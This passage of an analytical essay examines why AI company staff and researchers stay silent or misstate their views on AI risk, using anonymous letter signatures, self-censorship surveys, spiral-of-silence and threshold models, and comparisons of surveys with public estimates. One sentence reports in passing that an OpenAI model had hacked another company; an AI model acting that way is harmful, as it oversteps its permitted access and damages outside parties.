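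| Pacing the Frontier, all signatories | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |
| Pacing the Frontier, Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Pacing the Frontier, Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| Pacing the Frontier, OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Pacing the Frontier, Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Pacing the Frontier, other employers | 18 | 3 | 17% |

The shares slightly understate how many people withheld their legal names, because "Roon" counts as named, as do a few other signatories who gave only a single name.

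The last column doesn't reliably rank how frightened each company's staff are. Anthropic's chief executive signed too (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so its staff had little to fear from the company, yet 128 of them withheld their names. Some may have worried about a future employer, or about the American government if they were in the country on a visa. Others may have remembered the attack on Sam Altman's home three months earlier. Plenty of people also don't want a political statement to be the first search result for their name.

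Google's signatories were clearly more likely to stay anonymous than the rest. If every signatory had been equally likely to do so, a gap this large would appear by chance well under one time in a thousand. Google's staff may be more afraid of their employer, and the non-disparagement clause at Google DeepMind would give some of them a reason. But a much smaller proportion of Google's staff signed, so each named signature was more conspicuous there than at Anthropic, where nearly one employee in ten had signed.

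The April letter makes fear of Google a less convincing explanation for withheld names. It opposed a deal Google was close to signing, while several senior people at Google had endorsed the July letter. If staff had withheld their names mainly to avoid angering management, a much larger share should have done so in April, but about a third of signatories did each time. However, the two groups differed, since a large share of the April signatories worked in Google's Cloud unit, and the most frightened people may not have signed in April at all.

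These figures leave out people who never sign, which is the biggest obstacle to using them. Suppose 400 employees at each of two companies agree with a letter. At each company, 300 sign by name and 100 are afraid to be named. At the first, those 100 sign anonymously, so 25% of signatories are anonymous. At the second, the 100 are too frightened to trust the organisers and don't sign, so the anonymous share is 0% even though employees there are more afraid. An organiser who earns people's trust can also raise the anonymous share without anyone becoming more afraid.

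The "Right to Warn" letter is better evidence of fear despite its small size, because it criticised the signers' own employers and included people who had already left. Four of the five signers still working at an AI company withheld their names, all four of them at OpenAI, compared with two of the eight former employees. If employment made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in that direction would still occur about 9% of the time, so the difference is only suggestive. It fits the many accounts of people who spoke out only after resigning.

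### Self-censorship among academics

Researchers have studied silence more carefully on subjects other than AI. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues interviewed 41 professors to find out which conclusions their field treated as taboo, then surveyed 470 professors about ten of these conclusions, many concerning race or sex. The professors surveyed rated how confident they were that each conclusion was true, from 0% to 100%, and how reluctant they would be to share their views on it.

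For each of the ten taboo conclusions, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Those who were more confident that the conclusions were true reported more self-censorship. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones and as much fear of the consequences, including being fired. Tenure makes dismissal much less likely, so this result is hard to explain if people simply weigh the chance of a penalty, as Schauer's theory assumes. It fits Penney's theory better, because job security doesn't change what colleagues regard as normal.

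The percentages can't be applied to AI. Discussing extinction from AI is no longer taboo in most of the field, and some AI researchers have a financial reason for silence that few psychology professors share, because a former employer might cancel shares worth millions of dollars. The 470 were also volunteers, and the professors most interested in the subject were probably the most likely to reply. But the same design would work very well for AI. A survey could ask AI researchers for their estimate of the risk of extinction and how reluctant they would be to state it publicly, which would show whether people who put the risk at 50% hold back more than people who put it at 0.1%. Both groups might hold back, while those in the middle feel free to talk.

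For *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*, Greitens and Truex (2020) asked over 500 people who study China about their own experiences of repression. About 9% said that the Chinese authorities had "invited them to take tea", a euphemism for informal questioning, within the past ten years. About 5% reported some difficulty getting a visa, and 26% of those who did archival research had been refused access to material. Yet around 70% regarded self-censorship as a concern in their field. They were partly judging their colleagues, so this doesn't mean 70% had censored themselves.

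AI companies cannot deny anyone a visa, and an American engineer has far less to fear than someone whose research depends on a one-party state. Asking about events has the same advantage here, though. In the simple rule for deciding whether to speak, *p* is the chance of a penalty, and nobody has a good estimate of it for people who speak about AI risk. A survey could ask how many have had a manager tell them to delete a post, lost a grant after publishing an opinion or received a threat. It should also ask how many spoke publicly and were not penalized, since those people rarely make the news. If penalties are rare and Schauer is right about why people are silent, telling them how rare penalties are might free some of them to speak.

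### The evidence on sceptics

All the letters above call for more caution or for freedom to warn, and the cases in AIWI's collection are about safety. There seems to be no comparable letter in which AI company staff say that the danger is exaggerated, and so no anonymous signatures to count. No published survey seems to have measured how often people who think the risk of catastrophe is small keep that opinion to themselves. The evidence that they do consists of individual accounts and reasonable guesses about incentives.

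Movchan's survey may include a related kind of silence. Nearly one in four respondents said that their company overstated what its AI could do, and concerns about capability or accuracy counted towards the 82%. Someone who thinks her company's models are worse than advertised may also doubt that they will soon threaten humanity, but she could equally think that their successors will be dangerous. These answers therefore don't show what respondents think about AI risk.

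Dash (2025) claims in *The Majority AI View* that the most common opinion of AI within the technology industry, that it is useful but absurdly overhyped, is rarely voiced. Many engineers would recognise this description of their colleagues, but it is hard to tell whether an opinion is the most common one when people rarely mention it.

Surveys have measured what AI researchers think much better than what they withhold. Fortune (2026) notes that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted the concerns of nearly 4,000 researchers by topic and found that most were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. Malicious use was the most frequent topic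 in its table, at 10.6%. Researchers who worry about other things evidently say so in surveys, but they might still avoid saying it to a colleague who expects AI to cause human extinction.

The Institute for Classical Dialogue has invited junior staff at AI safety organisations such as METR, Apollo and Redwood to answer a four-minute questionnaire on whether they filter what they say in front of senior colleagues. No results seem to have appeared. The invitation says that silence is probably a serious problem in the field, which may attract people who agree and influence their answers. The questionnaire also covers deference to prestigious colleagues in general, from unasked technical questions to unpopular theories. To count the junior researchers who privately think the danger from AI is small but don't say so, it would also have to ask respondents how large they think the risk is.

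## How silence distorts the public picture of opinion

Silence distorts the public picture of opinion when worried people and sceptics keep quiet at different rates, and the size of the error is easy to calculate. If the rates were equal, the public would hear fewer voices but in the right proportions.

### The selection formula

Let *W* be the number of AI researchers who are worried about catastrophe and *S* the number who are not. Let *w* and *s* be the share of each group that speaks publicly. Then

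odds that a public voice is worried = (*W* / *S*) × (*w* / *s*).

Suppose 600 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI risk. If 5% of the worried researchers and 15% of the others speak publicly, the public hears from 30 who are worried and 60 who are not. Worried researchers are then a third of the public voices, although they are 60% of the whole group. The odds that a public voice is worried equal the true odds (1.5) multiplied by the ratio of speaking rates (one third), which gives 0.5.

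Reversing the rates produces the opposite error. If 15% of the worried researchers and 5% of the sceptics speak, the public hears from 90 worried researchers and 20 sceptics. The worried then seem to make up 82% of researchers, and the sceptics look like a fringe although they are 40%.

Listening to more people makes a reader more confident in the wrong figure without correcting it. With 100,000 researchers and the original rates, the public would hear 3,000 worried voices and 6,000 others, so a third of those heard would still be worried.

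An observer could correct for the distortion that silence causes if she knew how likely worried and unworried people each were to speak, but she has to guess. Suppose a third of the voices she hears are worried about AI risk, and she is sure only that neither group is more than three times as likely to speak as the other. The true share of worried people could then be anywhere from 14% to 60%.

One group can easily be several times as likely to speak up as another. People who signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from AI company staff, could add a public comment. In the copy that akrolsmir saved, 65 of the 867 named signatories did so (7.5%), compared with five of the 267 anonymous ones (1.9%). Named signatories were four times as likely to comment, so the comments mostly show what people who were willing to be named think.

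### The spiral of silence

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster, argued in 1974 that when one side of a debate speaks up less than the other, the gap can widen by itself. People fear isolation, so they watch which opinions seem to be winning. Those who feel outnumbered say less, which makes their side seem smaller still and discourages others who agree with them. She called this the spiral of silence. Nekmat (2019) suggests that misreadings of opinion online partly explain why the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election surprised so many people.

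In the example, 30 worried researchers and 60 others are speaking, so worried researchers appear to be in the minority. If a fifth of the remaining worried speakers stop each month and the others continue, about eight worried speakers are left after six months. They make up 12% of the speakers, although 600 of the 1,000 researchers are still just as worried.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of only 0.10 between how much support people thought their opinion had and whether they expressed it. The paper describes this relationship as stronger and more robust than previous work had suggested. It was no weaker online. The largest correlation, 0.34, was among people talking to family, friends or neighbours about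 issues that affected them personally.

A weak correlation of 0.10 between feeling outnumbered and staying silent can distort the public picture of opinion when few people speak. If about half speak, it corresponds to roughly 45% of those who feel outnumbered speaking and 55% of the rest. A worried majority of 60% that felt outnumbered would then make up 55% of those speaking, which is a small distortion. If only about one in ten speaks, the same correlation corresponds to rates of about 7% and 13%, and the 60% majority would make up only 45% of those speaking. Very few AI researchers discuss extinction in public, so even a weak effect could make a majority look like a minority.

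That calculation assumes that feeling outnumbered causes the silence, but the cause could run the other way, since outspoken people may assume that others agree with them. Following the same people over time would help, but Matthes notes in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* that few studies have done so. Matthes surveyed the same people three times about unemployment, and the results supported the theory. Nobody seems to have repeated this with AI researchers, some of whom, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, have not seemed deterred by being outnumbered.

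### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran studied people who go beyond silence and express opinions they don't hold. In his definitions, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, a person's private preference is what she would express without social pressure, and her public preference is what she conveys to others. Preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

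Misstating one's view distorts the picture more than silence does, because it removes a voice from one side and adds one to the other. Suppose ten of the 30 worried speakers become afraid to say what they think. If they fall silent, the worried make up 20 of 80 voices, or 25%. If they instead say that the danger is exaggerated, the worried make up 20 of 90, or 22%, and the public also hears ten more sceptics than before. The same thing happens in reverse when doubters at a safety organisation claim to believe that the odds of doom are high.

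Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise people. Before the Iranian revolution, neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah to fall, and according to Kuran (1989) even Ayatollah Khomeini was surprised. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communism misled everyone, including themselves, about how vulnerable their governments were. Once enough of them lost their fear in 1989, open opposition could grow very quickly.

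The weakness of this account is that it can explain almost any sudden change afterwards, because private preferences are hidden. When several AI company researchers spoke openly about extinction in September 2026, some of them had surely held that view for years. But AI had also improved enormously, and an OpenAI model had recently hacked another company, so others may have only just become worried.

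### How listeners judge a speaker's loyalties

Kuran's account doesn't fully explain why a group would penalise honest doubt from its own members. The economist Glenn Loury offers an explanation in which nobody needs to be foolish or intolerant. Loury (1994), in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, argues that listeners want to know whether a speaker shares their values, because they are more willing to trust unwelcome claims from someone who does. They can't observe her values directly, so they judge her by what she is willing to say. The argument has three steps:

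1. The people most faithful to a group's values are mostly those who most want to stay in good standing with it.
2. The group is known to shun people who say certain things.
3. Someone who says those things anyway is therefore less likely than other members to share the group's values.

Suppose an AI safety non-profit has 100 staff, of whom 90 are committed to its mission and ten are not. All ten of the uncommitted, and 27 of the committed, privately think that forecasts of extinction are too high. If all 37 doubters spoke openly, 27 of the doubters people heard (73%) would be committed, and expressing doubt would reveal little about anyone's commitment. But the committed doubters have more to lose. If only two of them speak, along with eight of the uncommitted, only 20% of the doubters people hear are committed. A colleague who suspects an outspoken doubter of being uncommitted will then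 be right four times in five, but only because such suspicion has kept most of the committed doubters quiet.

The same reasoning applies to a product team at an AI company if its members hear about extinction only from campaigners who want to shut the company down. An engineer who likes her job but is frightened by the technology has good reason to expect that her colleagues will take her for one of those campaigners if she voices that fear.

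An argument can become disreputable because of who else uses it. In the 1980s, Loury writes, American campaigners dismissed the claim that trade sanctions would hurt black South Africans, because its most visible proponent was the apartheid government. They dismissed it even when it came from Helen Suzman, who had spent her life fighting apartheid. The companies that strict AI rules would restrain often argue that such rules would do more harm than good. An independent researcher who agrees may worry about sounding like their lobbyist.

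Loury's three steps apply to listeners who know little else about the speaker, but even a long record of loyalty does not always protect her. In 1988 Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament and a well-known opponent of Nazism, had to resign after a speech that frankly described why ordinary Germans had admired Hitler. Loury concedes that this case does not fit his theory exactly.

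The theory also suggests that people with moderate opinions will go quiet first, because they don't want listeners to mistake them for zealots. Suppose that of 1,000 researchers, 100 are sure that AI will kill everyone, 100 are sure that the idea is absurd, and 800 are somewhere in between. If 20% of each extreme and 2% of the middle speak, the public hears from 20 people at each extreme and 16 in the middle. The middle group makes up 80% of the researchers but only 29% of those who speak. The two extremes are still heard in the right proportion to each other, but the field looks bitterly divided even though most researchers are unsure.

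Loury (2026), in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, argues that people now address many audiences at once, and that the risk of speaking depends on the harshest one. A post about AI risk may reach the writer's manager, her funders and people on both sides of the debate in the same afternoon. Loury concludes that public discussion comes to reflect how risky each belief is to express instead of how many people hold it. He supports this with reasoning and examples, mostly about race and universities, but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

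### Why one person's nerve can matter

In each of these theories, a person's decision to speak depends on what others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out the consequences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for her and she acts too.

Suppose ten researchers share the same worry about AI. The first will speak even if nobody else has, the second once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first speaks, which prompts the second, then the third, and so on until all ten have spoken.

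If the second person is slightly more cautious and waits for two others to speak instead of one, the first person speaks and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and nobody's opinion of AI has changed. Yet an outsider would see ten worried researchers in the first group and only one in the second, who would seem eccentric.

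The silence in the second group is also fragile. If one outsider speaks up, perhaps someone who has just resigned, two people will have spoken. That is enough for the two researchers who were waiting for two others to speak, and the rest follow. A small event may therefore be enough to make many people speak up suddenly. Their number is poor evidence of how strongly they feel, since the last to join may be doing little more than following the crowd. A group of ten sceptics waiting for the same numbers would behave the same way.

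The model is an illustration and not a forecast, because nobody knows AI researchers' thresholds. It also assumes that everyone can see who has spoken, which isn't true inside a large company.

### Open letters and common knowledge

An open letter can get the second group talking without an outsider. If its organisers collect signatures privately and promise to publish only when they have all ten, nobody has to go first. Each researcher knows she will appear beside nine others, which is enough for even the most cautious to sign.

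A public letter can also make agreement common knowledge, which a private survey can't. Agreement is common knowledge when everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Suppose a company emails each of its engineers separately to say that 60% of them are worried about catastrophe. Each engineer now knows the figure, but can't tell whether her colleagues received it or would admit to having read it. If the worried engineers sign a public letter, each can see the others' names and knows that the others can see hers. This is a remedy for pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do.

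In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction. It wrote in the preamble that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared those concerns. According to an article on techyes, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that it was a "very common misconception, even in the AI community" that there were only a handful of doomers. He kept the statement short because a list of remedies would have given people more to disagree with. Some experts who accepted the risk had not supported an earlier letter because it called for a six-month pause.

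People who disagreed with the statement had nowhere to sign, so the list of signatures could make it common knowledge that at least that many people agreed, but not how many disagreed. Connor Leahy, who ran an AI company in London, went too far when he said the statement showed it was "commonly accepted that the threats from AI are real" (ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

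Some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" gave the same reason for signing. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the different laboratories see that the others also want to slow down.

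But the letter showed less than Klingner hoped, because its signers asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he wanted any attempt to control the pace to be well planned, and thought a badly designed one could do more harm than good. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded from such comments that signing did not mean agreement.

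The letter's vagueness was partly deliberate. As Zvi points out, the more a letter says, the fewer people will sign it. Nate Soares complained that the phrase "emerging risks" let readers think of today's security failures while signatories thought of humanity's destruction. If he is right, the public learned accurately how many people had signed but got a misleadingly mild idea of what some of them feared. Axios also reported Sam Altman saying that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter, so its wording was not wholly independent of the companies.

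A letter from one camp can make the overall picture less accurate. It raises that camp's speaking rate, and if the other camp has no letter, the ratio in the selection formula moves further from one. The closest thing to an opposing letter that week was one in favour of openly available AI models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed it. The signatories were companies rather than their staff, and someone could support open models while fearing extinction.

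### Filters on AI opinion

At least five filters separate what people in AI believe from what the public hears, and they don't all skew the public picture in the same direction.

| Filter | Whose views go missing | Effect on the public picture |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' limits on speech | Staff who disagree with the company's message | Usually hides alarm, but hides doubt at companies that stress the danger |
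| Departures | Staff who are content enough to stay | Exaggerates alarm among insiders |
| The media's taste for extremes | People who are unsure or moderately worried | Exaggerates both ends, and recently alarm most of all |
| Company leaders who speak freely | Everyone below them | Makes a few people's views look like the industry's |
| Social pressure within each camp | Dissenters in that camp | Makes each camp look more united than it is |

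The second and third filters reinforce each other. Someone who resigns in fear has a story to tell, unlike a colleague who stays because she thinks the danger is manageable. After Jacob Coxon resigned, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts that AI could kill everyone very soon, which made a much more interesting article than nine experts putting the risk at 2% would have.

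Company leaders can skew the public picture of opinion in either direction. Jensen Huang's dismissal of extinction risk and Dario Amodei's warnings both reach far more people than any engineer's opinion, and both men have a great deal of money at stake. Coxon claimed in his resignation thread that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, even the leaders who seem most alarmed may be understating their worry, but the claim rests on one person's account of private conversations.

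The effects of these filters multiply. In the example of 600 worried researchers and 400 others, all would speak equally often without the filters. If employers' limits halve the worried group's speaking rate, and journalists are three times as likely to quote a worried researcher as one of the others, the odds that a quoted researcher is worried are 1.5 × ½ × 3 = 2.25, so 69% of the voices the public hears are worried. If journalists were only twice as likely to quote the worried, the two filters would cancel and the public would hear the true share of 60%.

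The apparent share would be right only by luck, and removing the employers' limits alone would raise it to 75%. So freeing one group to speak will not necessarily give a truer picture of how many people agree with it. This is a poor argument for keeping the limits, because the public also needs to hear people's reasons and evidence.

### Comparing surveys with public statements

Anonymous surveys avoid some of these filters, so comparing them with public statements might show how large the distortion is. The usual benchmark is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to Kestin and Soares, the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The survey is old by the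 field's standards, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used it as the benchmark for researchers' views in November 2026.

The best-known public estimates are higher. Those in the table come from Axios and from Klainerman's (2026) *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
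| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no date |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Extinction |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, with no date |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI (reported) | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

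Many of the survey's respondents must have given high figures, because the mean is more than three times the median. The less worried half answered 5% or lower, so the more worried half must have averaged at least 27% for the overall mean to reach 16.2%. Hinton's and Amodei's estimates would not have stood out in that half, so the survey doesn't show that public voices are several times as alarmed as the field. It does suggest that the public seldom hears numbers from the less worried half. People who think the risk is negligible, or that nobody can sensibly put a number on it, tend not to publish an estimate, so any list of public estimates will leave most of them out.

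The estimates also cover different time spans, assume different conditions and describe different outcomes. Wording matters a good deal too. In the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical answer doubled when the question specified humans losing control of AI. The estimates were also made at different times, and someone who would have said 5% in 2023 could honestly say 20% now.

The choice of respondents can matter even more. The median estimate was about 50% among people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard. In a forecasting survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of respondents gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Epoch AI described them roughly as junior AI professionals with opinions common in the safety community. Both groups answered in private,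 but neither was representative of AI researchers.

Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question, and they estimated the risk at 10%, twice the researchers' median. This may not mean that public writing expresses more alarm than researchers feel. Models learn from public writing, but developers also train them in how to answer sensitive questions, and their training data may have included writing about the survey itself.

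In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. By the first evening, signatures on the milder July letter amounted to only about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The gap between these figures does not show a large hidden majority, because the 4% is a share of all employees, including salespeople and recruiters, and not signing a letter is different from opposing it.

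The available figures cannot show whether AI researchers' public statements differ from their beliefs, in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) solves part of the problem by asking different groups the same questions at the same time. The median forecast for when AI would reliably complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), and 2037 among the public. But detecting self-censorship would also require comparing people's private answers with their own earlier public statements.

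A survey of researchers' private views would need to look for two gaps. Suppose 50 of 500 researchers have given public estimates of the risk of extinction, typically 10%. In private, those 50 typically say 20% and the other 450 say 3%. The public then underestimates how worried the 50 are, because they have softened their views, but overestimates how worried the whole field is, because the 50 are more worried than most of their colleagues. A sceptic who called the public debate too alarmist and a campaigner who said researchers were playing down their fears would both be right.
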